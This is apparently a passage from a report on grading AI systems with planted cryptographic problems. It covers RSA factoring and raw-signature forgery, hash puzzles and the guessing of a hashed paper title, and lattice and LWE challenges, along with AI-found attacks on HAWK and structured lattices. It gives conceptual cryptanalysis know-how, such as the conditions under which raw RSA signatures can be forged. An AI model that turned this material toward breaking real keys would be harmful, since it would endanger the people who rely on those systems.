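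Around the length of RSA-260, either cutting the whole computation to a tenth or having ten times the budget would let a solver factor numbers about 85 bits longer. That is more than twice the difference in length between RSA-250 and RSA-260. An AI system could also download and run CADO-NFS, and its budget would then determine how large a number it could factor.

A test-maker who wants to measure anything else has to fix the amount of computing and compare the system with CADO-NFS on the same machines. Measuring the computing time at several lengths also helps, because better engineering usually cuts it by a similar factor at every length, whereas a fundamentally better algorithm makes it rise more slowly as the numbers get longer. Numbers of 300 to 400 bits are enough to start with, since existing programs factor them in minutes to days. The test-maker should generate new numbers instead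 of reusing solved challenges.

### Forging signatures without factoring

RSA keys protect digital signatures as well as messages. Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria have found a way to forge some signatures without factoring the key. An RSA public key is a semiprime N and an exponent e. The owner, who knows the factors of N, can compute a secret exponent d. To sign a message, written as a number M, the owner raises M to the power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder again, which gives M back.

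In this raw form of RSA, multiplying the signatures on 2 and 3 gives a valid signature on 6. An attacker who has signatures on many small primes can sign any product of those primes. Most numbers have larger prime factors, so the new attack uses a 2007 version of the number field sieve to handle arbitrary messages. The attacker first asks a signing device or service to apply the secret exponent to a very large number of chosen values. After a long computation, the attacker can forge signatures without further access to the signer and without knowing the factors of N.

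| Key length in bits | Operations to forge | Operations to factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^65 | 2^80 |
| 2,048 | 2^90 | 2^112 |
| 3,072 | 2^105 | 2^128 |
| 4,096 | 2^119 | 2^144 |

These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, which notes that the paper has yet to pass peer review. The Russian magazine Хакер reports that the researchers carried out the attack on a 1,024-bit key over several months, using about 1,380 core-years on a university cluster. They estimate that factoring such a key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. Scaling up from RSA-250 with the formula gives 540,000. The researchers wrote their code without AI and used no GPUs, and one of them, Nadia Heninger, thinks that using either would almost certainly reduce the resources the attack needs.

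The attack needs a device that will apply the secret exponent to any number it receives. Common signature schemes don't allow this because they first pad the message, which means converting it into a long number with a prescribed format. Some hardware security modules and services for anonymous tokens do allow it. For Privacy Pass, a system that Apple and Cloudflare use to check visitors without identifying them, an attacker would have to collect about 2^43 tokens, or nearly nine trillion. Heninger compares this number to the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day, but most versions of the system change their keys regularly.

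None of this helps a solver that receives only N and must factor it. But if a test asks an AI system to forge a signature and gives it access to a raw signing service, the task is much easier than one would expect from the length of N. At 2,048 bits, forging takes about four million times fewer operations than factoring.

AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with researchers from San Diego and Inria, extended the attack to some padded signatures. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды*, they showed that fixed padding does not protect a signature if the attacker controls at least about half of the block being signed. Their method improved on the best known attack of this kind on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600.

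The agents also found a better way to factor many numbers of the same length. If a solver uses the same m for all of them, the values a − bm are also the same, so it can search once for the ones that factor into small primes and reuse them. Don Coppersmith proposed this kind of sharing in 1993. DeepMind's method reportedly cuts the work for each further 1,024-bit key to about a thirtieth of what earlier batch techniques needed. Factoring 100 semiprimes of equal length may therefore take far less than 100 times the work of factoring one, so a test-maker can't treat them as 100 independent tasks.

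### The November rumours

On 24 November 2026, Aaronson commented on his blog that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had "Factoring in P", meaning a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but that he didn't know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA*. The same article mentions factoring results that Google Research published on 25 November, which concern subexponential algorithms and don't break RSA. The number field sieve is already subexponential, so a faster subexponential algorithm could still leave 2,048-bit numbers far out of reach.

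The rumour spread when the app developer Franz Bruckhoff wrote on 28 November that a leading AI laboratory was said to have broken 2,048-bit RSA. Elon Musk replied the next day that he had heard this from a few people. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told Reuters on 30 November that its experts were reviewing the claim (Hindustan Times, *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked*, 2026). A prediction market put the chance of a break by the end of the year at 3% (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

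The research Anthropic published on 30 November concerned lattice problems, not RSA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). By early December no laboratory had claimed a fast factoring algorithm, and nobody had published the factors of RSA-2048. A laboratory with a practical method could prove it by posting one of those factors, as Lu did for RSA-260. The lack of such a post is weaker evidence against a polynomial-time algorithm that, like those claimed for 3-SAT, is too slow to be practical at this length.

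### Quantum computers

In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast factoring algorithm for quantum computers. It relies on the repeating pattern of remainders left when the powers of a number are divided by N. With N = 21, the powers of 2 leave 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1 and then 2 again, so the pattern has length 6. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2³ = 8. Since 8² − 1 is a multiple of 21, its factors 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 + 1 = 9 must share divisors with 21, and these are 7 and 3. If the length is odd or the shared divisors are just 1 and N, the solver starts again with another number.

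For a large N, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer can process many powers in superposition and use interference to find the pattern's length. With ordinary multiplication, the number of operations grows roughly as the cube of the length of N. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits would therefore multiply the work by about eight, compared with about a billion for the number field sieve. Longer numbers would still be harder to factor, but the difficulty would increase much more slowly with length.

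Estimates of the necessary hardware have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million imperfect qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the number of qubits to fewer than a million, running for less than a week. A preprint from the French company Alice & Bob gives 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. The company had estimated 350,000 qubits in 2023.

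Alice & Bob's design uses cat qubits, which are made of light trapped in an oscillator and strongly resist bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error. The estimate assumes each qubit can go 100 years without a bit flip, but the company has so far achieved an average of 44 minutes. With about an hour between bit flips, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits. The largest existing array has 6,100 qubits of a different kind and isn't a working computer for this purpose. The largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on actual hardware is 21, according to *Is RSA broken?*.

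## How finely can difficulty be set with a hash function?

A test-maker can use a hash function to set the average number of guesses needed to solve a puzzle, accurate to within a fraction of one percent. But as far as anyone knows, a solver can do little except guess, so harder puzzles require more computing and no more skill.

The hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Changing one letter of the input changes about half of those bits, in a pattern that nobody can predict without running the function. A preimage of an output is any input that produces it. For a cryptographic hash function, it should be infeasible to find a preimage of a given output, or a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same output.

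### Hidden bits and leading zeros

Nobody could search all the possible inputs to SHA-256, so a maker who wants a solvable puzzle has to reveal most of the answer. Suppose the maker hashes a random string of 128 bits, then publishes the hash and the first 88 bits of the string. The solver has to find the other 40 bits by trying the 2^40 possible endings, and on average hashes half of them, about 550 billion, before finding the match. At a billion hashes a second, which one graphics processor can manage, this takes about nine minutes. Each additional hidden bit doubles the time.

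| Hidden bits | Average number of tries | Average time at a billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520,000 | Half a millisecond |
| 30 | 540 million | Half a second |
| 40 | 550 billion | 9 minutes |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10^14 | 6.5 days |
| 60 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 18 years |
| 80 | 6.0 × 10^23 | 19 million years |

The maker can also adjust the difficulty in steps much smaller than a bit. If the missing part is a random number below one trillion, raising the limit to 1.01 trillion makes the puzzle 1% harder. But the visible part has to be different in every puzzle. If 1,000 puzzles shared the same 88 visible bits, a solver could hash each possible ending once and compare the result with all 1,000 published hashes.

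The maker of a hidden-bits puzzle knows the answer, and it is almost certainly the only one. The chance that another of the 2^40 endings gives the same 256-bit hash is about 1 in 10^65.

In a leading-zeros puzzle, the solver instead has to find any input whose hash starts with k zero bits. The puzzle's maker doesn't know an answer and would have to search for one like everyone else, but anyone can check an answer with a single hash. Adam Back used such puzzles in Hashcash, an anti-spam scheme he proposed in 1997. The sender of an email has to find a number that, when hashed together with the recipient's address and the date, gives an output starting with, for example, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million tries, which is little computing for one message but a lot for someone who sends millions.

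A puzzle that requires a hash with k leading zero bits takes 2^k tries on average, about twice as many as a puzzle that hides k bits of the input. The hidden-bits solver searches a list of 2^k candidates that contains the answer, and on average finds it about halfway through. The leading-zeros solver has no list that is guaranteed to contain an answer, and each new input has the same 1 in 2^k chance of success.

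Bitcoin uses a leading-zeros puzzle to decide who may add the next block of transactions to its ledger. The hash, read as a number, must be below a target, which the network adjusts about every two weeks so that someone succeeds roughly every ten minutes. In late 2025 Bitcoin's official difficulty was about 150 trillion. One unit corresponds to about 2^32 hashes, so a block took about 6.4 × 10^23 hashes, or 2^79. The difficulty has changed since then, but it would have to double to raise that exponent by one.

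### How much luck matters

Solving times for leading-zeros puzzles vary widely. Each try has the same small chance of success, so the number of tries follows a geometric distribution, like the number of die rolls needed to get a six. About 5% of puzzles (e^-3) take more than three times the mean, and another 5% take less than a twentieth of it. Failed tries bring the solver no closer, so after an hour of searching the expected remaining time is the same as it was at the start. Hidden-bits puzzles vary less because each failed try rules out a candidate, and none takes more than about twice the mean.

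Luck can easily hide a small difference in difficulty. If two identical computers start at the same moment, one on a puzzle with 40 zeros and the other on a puzzle with 41, the computer with the harder puzzle finishes first a third of the time.

The maker can reduce the effect of luck by replacing one puzzle with m smaller ones and requiring all the answers. For example, 64 puzzles with 34 leading zeros each take as many tries on average as one puzzle with 40, because 64 × 2^34 = 2^40. For a single puzzle, the standard deviation of the number of tries is about as large as the mean. For the total over m independent puzzles, the mean grows by a factor of m but the standard deviation only by √m, so the relative spread shrinks by a factor of √m, in this case from 100% to 12.5%. Only about 1% of such sets of 64 take more than 1.3 times the mean.

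Hidden-bits puzzles start with a relative spread of 58%, which the same split into 64 puzzles reduces to 7%. Ari Juels and John Brainard proposed bundles of hidden-bits puzzles in 1999, so that a server under attack could make each visitor do some work before connecting. A bundle also lets a test-maker give partial credit. A solver that runs out of time after 40 of the 64 answers scores 40, whereas a factoring run that stops early has produced no partial answer to score.

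### What the random-oracle bound covers

Cryptographers can prove how hard these puzzles are if they treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that gives each new input a completely random output and repeats that output if the input is entered again. A solver can then learn an input's output only by asking the oracle. After t different tries at a puzzle with k hidden bits, the solver has found the answer with probability t/2^k. If the puzzle instead asks for an output with k leading zeros, the probability is at most t/2^k. With k = 80, a solver that makes a billion tries a second for 36 years has about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

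The bound applies to every solver running on an ordinary computer, whatever it computes between tries, while the lower bounds for planted cliques each cover only one class of algorithms. A quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm would need only about 2^(k/2) queries, or some 800,000 for 40 hidden bits.

SHA-256 is a short public program rather than a random oracle, so a solver can study how it works. Nobody has proved that finding its preimages requires nearly as many steps as guessing. Some Bitcoin miners already save about a fifth of the work with AsicBoost, which reuses part of the calculation for several candidates.

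A proof in the random-oracle model can also fail completely with a real hash function. In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Their examples were artificial, but *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, a mailing-list post (Dillinger, 2025), describes a more practical case. In some proof systems, a verifier asks random questions to test whether the prover knows something. To avoid this exchange, the prover can generate the questions by hashing the proof so far. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation found a way to produce proofs that look valid even though the prover lacks the knowledge. The attack doesn't find preimages, so it doesn't help solve a search puzzle.

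The best evidence that SHA-256 has no shortcut is that one would be worth a lot of money. Bitcoin miners earn 3.125 bitcoins per block, or about $190,000 at the price of $61,200 given in *Anthropic makalesi kripto dünyasını ikiye böldü*. At about 144 blocks a day, they earn about $27 million daily. A miner might keep a modest shortcut secret, but a large one would be hard to hide because blocks would appear much faster. Some designers also trust hash functions more than the alternatives. After Anthropic published its lattice research on 30 November 2026, the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said it vindicated Bitcoin's and Ethereum's "hash-only roadmaps", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

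The more closely a hash function resembles a random oracle, the less a test based on it measures a solver's ability. A ten-line program does as well as the most capable AI system if both compute the same number of hashes.

### Weakened hash functions

Skill does matter when the hash function is weaker. Most hash functions repeat a simple scrambling step many times, and cryptographers test their methods on versions with fewer repetitions. Reports that a hash function is "broken" usually refer to collisions. A computer can find a collision for the old function MD5 in seconds, but the best known way to find a preimage takes about 2^123 steps, not much better than the 2^128 needed for guessing.

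One way to find a preimage is to translate the search into a logic formula and give it to a SAT solver. In 2007 Debapratim De, Abishek Kumarasubramanian and Ramarathnam Venkatesan used this method on MD4, which has 48 steps, and found preimages for a version with 39. Gaining four more steps took until 2022, when Oleg Zaikin reached 43 by dividing the formula into many easier ones.

In 2011 the designers of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard, opened a contest to break versions with 1 to 12 rounds instead of 24. They shortened the output to 80 bits in the preimage challenges, so guessing would take about 2^80 tries. By 2017 contestants had found preimages for three rounds. In 2021 Congming Wei and colleagues published an attempt at four rounds that matched 78 of the 80 bits.

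| Function | Full version | Weakened version | Work to find a preimage | Work by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak-224 | 24 rounds | 3 rounds | About 2^39, carried out | 2^224 |
| Keccak-224 | 24 rounds | 4 rounds | About 2^207, calculated | 2^224 |
| SHA-256 | 64 steps | 45 steps | About 2^255.5, calculated | 2^256 |

Ting Li and Yao Sun published the two Keccak-224 results in 2019, and Dmitry Khovratovich, Christian Rechberger and Alexandra Savelieva published the SHA-256 result in 2012. Adding one round to Keccak increased the work from an afternoon's computing to far more than anyone could ever do, so changing the number of rounds adjusts difficulty only very coarsely. A test-maker could adjust it more finely by weakening the function and also revealing part of the input. With 40 hidden bits, for example, guessing takes about 2^39 tries, and a solver that needs far fewer must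 have discovered something about the function.

Researchers study ciphers in the same way. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, has ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal version of its Claude Mythos model had found a way to attack a simplified version with seven rounds, as Hindustan Times' *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday* reports. A method published in 2013 could already attack seven rounds in about 2^99 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key, so Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) calls the AI's result an improved attack. It is faster than the earlier attacks on seven rounds but does not break the full ten.

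On 2 December three US agencies said that AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use today. The agencies did not name the systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), so it is unclear whether any hash functions are affected.

### A title guessed in less than an hour

On 30 November 2026 the security researcher Michael Debono found a preimage for a hash made with full SHA-3. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had posted the hash, made from the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, so that he could later prove he had obtained the paper before its release. Less than an hour afterwards, according to Freedom Bunker, Debono posted a 126-character title, beginning "Quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for integral lattices", that gave the same hash. The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does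 not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the outlet repeated the calculation and got the same match.

In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) instead credits the hash to Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano. He later called Hoskinson a cryptocurrency executive rather than a cryptographer but kept the name, as the extract in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) shows. The hash that Debono matched was Kobeissi's, since Freedom Bunker reproduces Kobeissi's post with the hash in it and The Block checked the title against that hash. Hoskinson may have posted a hash too, but the post of his that Aaronson links to can't be the one Debono answered within the hour. The number in an X post's web address encodes when it was posted, and Hoskinson's post is about ten hours older than Debono's.

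Aaronson says Debono got the title basically by guessing everything it could plausibly be. Debono didn't find a weakness in SHA-3. He thanked two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable. His post doesn't give the number of titles he tried or mention any other hints he may have had.

There are about 10^180 strings of 126 letters and spaces, but very few are plausible titles for a paper on cryptanalysis. Suppose a guesser has the right sentence structure, with ten places where the wording is uncertain and eight options for each. That makes 8^10 combinations, about a billion, which a graphics processor can hash in roughly a second. A title with one wrong word, hyphen or capital letter gives an unrelated hash, but the guesser can include these variations in the search and immediately recognize the right title by its matching hash.

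The difficulty of a hash puzzle therefore depends on how many candidates a solver has to try, which can be far fewer than the answer's length suggests. A dictionary contains only tens of thousands of eight-letter English words, for example, although there are 26^8, or about 200 billion, possible eight-letter strings. Language models are particularly good at proposing likely text, so an answer that a person made up may be much easier for them than its length suggests. Adding random bits avoids this problem. Kobeissi could have added 128 random bits to the title before hashing it and published them after the paper came out. Until then, someone who guessed the exact title could not have confirmed it.

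## What do lattice challenges grade, and how firm are the grades?

Lattice challenges measure how well a solver can find unusually short vectors in spaces of many dimensions. A test-maker can adjust the difficulty of these challenges in several ways, and they have stronger theoretical support than the other planted problems described so far. But estimates of the work needed to solve them are less settled than those for factoring. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack, found by one of its AI models, that removed more than 40 of the 150 bits of security claimed for one lattice scheme.

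### Short vectors and noisy equations

A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of all the sums of whole-number multiples of a few vectors, called a basis. For example, (16, 27) and (9, 16) form a basis of a lattice in the plane. Three times the first vector minus five times the second is (3, 1), which is much shorter than either. The shortest-vector problem (SVP) asks for the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given a basis. In two dimensions, a method much like Euclid's algorithm finds it quickly. In a general lattice with hundreds of dimensions, the best known methods take exponential time. A challenge's creator can plant short vectors by starting with a short basis, here (3, 1) and (−1, 4), and publishing a longer basis for the same lattice.

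Most lattice cryptography relies on a planted problem called learning with errors (LWE). The maker chooses a secret list of numbers s, a random table of numbers A, and a list of small random errors e, then publishes A and

b = As + e mod q,

where "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The solver has to find s. Each row of the table gives a linear equation in the secret numbers, but most of the equations are slightly wrong.

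Ngo, in *A quasi-poly. time quantum algorithm for EDCP over power-of-two moduli*, gives an example with q = 11 and the secret (2, 3). Without errors, the equations are

5·s1 + 2·s2 = 5
s1 − 3·s2 = 4
4·s1 + 7·s2 = 7

and any two of them determine the secret. Errors of 1, 0 and −1 change the right-hand sides to 6, 4 and 6. A solver who knows only that no error is larger than 1 now finds five pairs that fit: (2, 3), (3, 7), (7, 8), (9, 2) and (10, 6). The best fit is (3, 7), which needs only one error, although the maker planted (2, 3).

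More equations remove the ambiguity. A wrong pair fits each new equation with probability 3/11, so with eight equations, some wrong pair fits them all in fewer than one puzzle in 250. With hundreds of unknowns, enough equations still determine the secret, but there are far too many candidates to try. Elimination fails because the errors add up until they hide the answer, as they do with noisy parity equations.

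The difficulty depends mainly on the dimension (the number of unknowns), the modulus q and the size of the errors. More unknowns or larger errors make the problem harder. A larger modulus makes it easier if the errors stay the same size, because their size relative to q matters most.

A test-maker who uses very small errors also has to limit the number of equations. Suppose every error is −1, 0 or 1. Then the difference d between the two sides of each equation is one of these numbers, so d(d − 1)(d + 1) = 0, which is an exact cubic equation in the unknowns. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge pointed out in 2011 that a solver can make these cubic equations linear by treating each product of unknowns as a new unknown. With 100 original unknowns there are about 177,000 such products, and a solver with somewhat more equations than that can find the secret by ordinary elimination.

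### From the hardest lattices to random ones

For planted formulas and cliques, researchers assume that random instances are hard. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that random instances of some lattice problems are hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. His problem was to find a short nonzero integer vector x for which Ax = 0 mod q, where A is a random matrix. He showed that anyone who could do this efficiently for a reasonable share of random matrices could also find fairly short vectors in every lattice.

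To see why, we start with any lattice and a basis whose vectors are too long. The basis vectors span a cell that repeats throughout the lattice. We divide this cell into q^n small boxes, where n is the dimension, and draw many random displacements that are shorter than the basis vectors but long enough to land in each box with almost equal probability. The box labels form a random table A. A short solution x combines the labels so that they cancel, so the same combination of displacements ends at a lattice point, after a small correction for the size of the boxes. This gives a new lattice vector shorter than the old basis vectors. Repeating the process gives a shorter and shorter basis.

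Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE in 2005, showing that a fast algorithm for random LWE instances would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in every lattice. If the errors are large enough for the theorem to apply, the generator can't have an unnoticed weakness that makes its instances much easier than lattice problems in general.

But nobody has proved that the worst-case problems are hard. The theorems concern vectors within some polynomial factor of the shortest length, and researchers don't expect that version to be NP-complete, so even a proof that P and NP differ would probably not show that it is hard.

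The guarantee also becomes very weak at practical sizes. Sanjit Chatterjee, Neal Koblitz, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar calculated in 2016 that Regev's argument multiplies the work by about 2^504 in dimension 1,024. An attack on LWE that took 2^100 steps would yield a worst-case algorithm that takes about 2^604 steps. Known methods should need only about 2^300 steps for a lattice of that size, so such an attack wouldn't contradict what researchers believe about the worst case.

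The theorem often doesn't cover deployed systems. For 512 unknowns, Regev's proof requires errors with a standard deviation of at least 18. The smallest version of ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on encryption keys, has 512 unknowns, but its errors have a standard deviation of about 1.2.

### Challenges without a trusted answer key

The Technical University of Darmstadt has published lattice challenges since 2008. Its SVP Challenge uses random lattices with nothing planted in them, so nobody knows the answers in advance. An entrant has to submit a vector at most 5% longer than theory predicts for the shortest one. Anyone can check that the vector belongs to the lattice and measure it.

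Better methods have mattered at least as much as faster computers. In 2019 Martin Albrecht, Léo Ducas and colleagues solved a challenge in dimension 151 about 400 times faster than the previous record-holders had solved one in dimension 150. Two years later Ducas, Marc Stevens and Wessel van Woerden reached dimension 180 in 52 days on one server with four graphics processors, and others have since gone further. Adding ten dimensions makes the search roughly eight times as much work, so a test-maker can adjust the difficulty in fairly small steps by changing the dimension.

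Darmstadt added an LWE Challenge in 2016. Its instances have 40 to 120 unknowns, and the standard deviation of the errors ranges from 0.5% to 7% of the modulus. In 2022 Wenwen Xia and colleagues reported solving an instance with 90 unknowns and a standard deviation of 0.5%, and one with 40 unknowns and a standard deviation of 3.5%. Both were near the limit of what anyone could solve, so errors seven times as large, relative to the modulus, made up for 50 fewer unknowns.

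Several institutions generated these instances together so that none of them would know the secrets. Each secret number existed only as a set of random shares that add up to it, with each share on a different party's computers. The parties could multiply and add using their own shares and combine only the final result, b. With the RSA numbers, everyone had to trust one company's word that it had destroyed the factors. To check an answer to a lattice instance, anyone can subtract the product As from b and see whether the differences are all small. For 40 unknowns the challenge provides 1,600 equations, and a wrong answer would give differences spread over the whole range.

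Eric Crockett and Chris Peikert designed their 2016 challenges for Ring-LWE, a structured version of LWE, to expose faulty instances. An instance whose errors are too large has no recoverable answer but looks exactly like a proper one, so solvers could fail on it for decades and wrongly conclude that the problem is hard. Crockett and Peikert generated and published 32 instances for each challenge. They then used a public source of random numbers to pick one to remain as the challenge, and revealed the secrets of the other 31. If one of the 32 had been faulty, it would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

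### How researchers estimate the work

The usual attack on LWE uses A, b and q to build a lattice containing an unusually short vector, made up of the errors and, if the secret numbers are small, the secret itself. The solver looks for this vector with block reduction, which repeatedly improves a basis by solving the shortest-vector problem exactly within blocks of β neighbouring basis vectors. Larger blocks produce shorter vectors, but the work grows exponentially with β. To estimate an instance's difficulty, researchers calculate the smallest β that should reveal the planted vector, then the computation needed to search one block of that size.

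The fastest way to search a large block is sieving. A program collects a very large list of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that point in nearly the same direction, which leaves shorter vectors. The standard estimate for a block of size β is 2^(0.292β) operations. Breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM requires a β of about 400, or about 2^117 operations. A quantum computer was expected to lower the factor from 0.292 to 0.265, and in 2021 a new algorithm lowered it further to 0.257, a reduction of about three bits at β = 400. *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns*, a mailing-list post, argued that even this reduction should prompt a re-evaluation of every lattice scheme.

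These formulas leave out many smaller parts of the computation. The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, made a more detailed estimate that breaking the smallest version would take 2^151 gates (elementary logical operations). They thought this estimate might be wrong by a factor of about 2^16 in either direction.

A dispute over another method, the dual attack, shows how an error can enter such estimates. The solver looks for short combinations of the equations in which A almost cancels. The same combination of the numbers in b is then small if b came from LWE, but could be anything if b is random. One combination gives only weak evidence, so the solver guesses part of the secret and adds up the evidence from a huge number of combinations. The right guess should get the highest score.

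In 2022 MATZOV, a unit of the Israeli military, claimed that an improved dual attack put all three versions of Kyber below NIST's security targets. The calculation treated the contributions to a wrong guess's score as independent. Ducas and Ludo Pulles showed in 2023 that this assumption leads to contradictions at the claimed sizes, because there are so many wrong guesses that some should beat the right one. Kévin Carrier and colleagues later analysed a variant without relying on the assumption, and still found Kyber between about 4 and 12 bits below the targets. Nobody can carry out an attack of that size, but a test-maker whose estimates are off by ten bits, a factor of about a thousand, could easily put instances in the wrong order.

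### Neural networks trained on noisy equations

Emily Wenger, Kristin Lauter and colleagues have attacked LWE with transformers, the kind of neural network used in language models. They train a network to predict b from a row of A, with the secret fixed. If the network learns to do this even roughly, they can find the nonzero entries of the secret by changing one number in the row at a time and seeing which changes affect the prediction.

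Their first attack, in 2022, worked with up to 128 unknowns, of which only three or four were nonzero. By 2024 they could recover secrets with 512 unknowns and a modulus as small as ML-KEM's, but with no more than 11 nonzero entries. A real ML-KEM secret of that length has about 352. The method also depends heavily on conventional lattice reduction, which they apply to the equations before training. These results therefore give no reason to lower the difficulty estimates for ordinary LWE. They do show that the number of nonzero entries also affects difficulty, so a test-maker who reports only the dimension and modulus omits important information.

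### HAWK loses much of its strength

AI systems have done much better at finding mathematical attacks. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for signatures that can withstand quantum computers. When NIST announced the candidates in May 2026, it said HAWK's designers still had to improve understanding of its "relatively novel security assumptions" (*Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026).

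In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had developed in about 60 hours for around $100,000. The person directing it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. Straznickas and Weis give the details in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Weis is the engineer who later factored RSA-896.

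HAWK's secret key is a short basis of a square grid, which has 1,024 dimensions in HAWK-512. The public key gives only the lengths of the basis vectors and the angles between them. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find vectors with the same lengths and angles. Daniël van Gent and Pulles showed in 2025 that knowing an unusual symmetry of the grid would make this much easier, but did not show how to find one from the public key.

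Claude found a way to obtain the missing symmetry. HAWK treats each list of n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial, and changing the sign of every second coefficient turns the secret basis into a different basis. An attacker can use the public key alone to construct a smaller, n-dimensional lattice in which one of the shortest vectors describes the change from the first basis to the second, and this vector provides the symmetry. Using earlier work by Ducas, the attacker can find it by searching for shortest vectors in only n/2 + 1 dimensions. Further searches of at most that size recover a working key.

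| Version | Search dimension before | Search dimension now | Gates for the full attack before | Gates for the full attack now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a challenge version) | 211 | 129 | Not stated | Not stated, but carried out |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Straznickas and Weis recovered HAWK-256 keys within a few hours on a 96-core server. Recovering keys for the larger versions is still infeasible. NIST's page *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its designers. They could have restored its security with larger keys, but according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), HAWK would then have lost the speed and small size that were its main advantages.

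Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* points out that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough application of known tools. That is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on hardness estimates, because HAWK had been through two years of expert review and the tools for a much better attack were already available.

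The same paper also shows how much a grade depends on how it is estimated. For one search in the HAWK-256 attack, the simple sieving formula gives 2^38 operations, while a gate count gives 2^52. For the full attack on HAWK-512, Straznickas and Weis prove a bound of 2^108 gates, but their heuristic estimate is about 2^81. None of these figures includes the work of moving data in and out of memory, which is substantial in sieving.

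### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four more papers on lattices and said that its unreleased Claude models had found the results. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for structured lattices.

In ordinary LWE, the table A consists of independent random numbers, so a 256 by 256 table has 65,536 of them. A structured scheme needs only the first row. It makes each new row by shifting the previous one by one place and changing the sign of the number that wraps around. This reduces the table to 256 numbers and makes calculations much faster. ML-KEM combines several such blocks, each of size n = 256. The number of blocks depends on the rank k, which is 2, 3 or 4 for different security levels.

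CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in the rank. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a group of cryptographers, several of whom saw the results two weeks before publication. For a fixed rank, the time is quasi-polynomial in n, like the search for a planted clique, whereas researchers had expected exponential growth.

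The number of steps in the attack depends heavily on the constant factor in the exponent. If the exponent were exactly log n, to base 2, the attack would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps on ML-KEM, which would be alarming. An exponent 16 times larger would make it 2^1024. CIRG used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a related signature standard. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports the figure as 2^1000 qubits, but CIRG's statement refers to operations. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are still impractical.

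The standards also keep n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k, which makes the attack harder. Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai, notes that the attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption could depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that dependence. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the modulus and the size of the errors also strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and Anthropic's paper calls the attack impractical for the two standards.

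Earlier signs had suggested that structure might be a weakness. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) points out that quantum computers could break, in polynomial time, Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data if it used the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM. Gentry's system used lattices of rank 1, and many cryptographers hoped that higher ranks would be safe. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. In their present form, these attacks are unlikely to affect real keys, because the underlying 3-SAT algorithm saves nothing at practical sizes.

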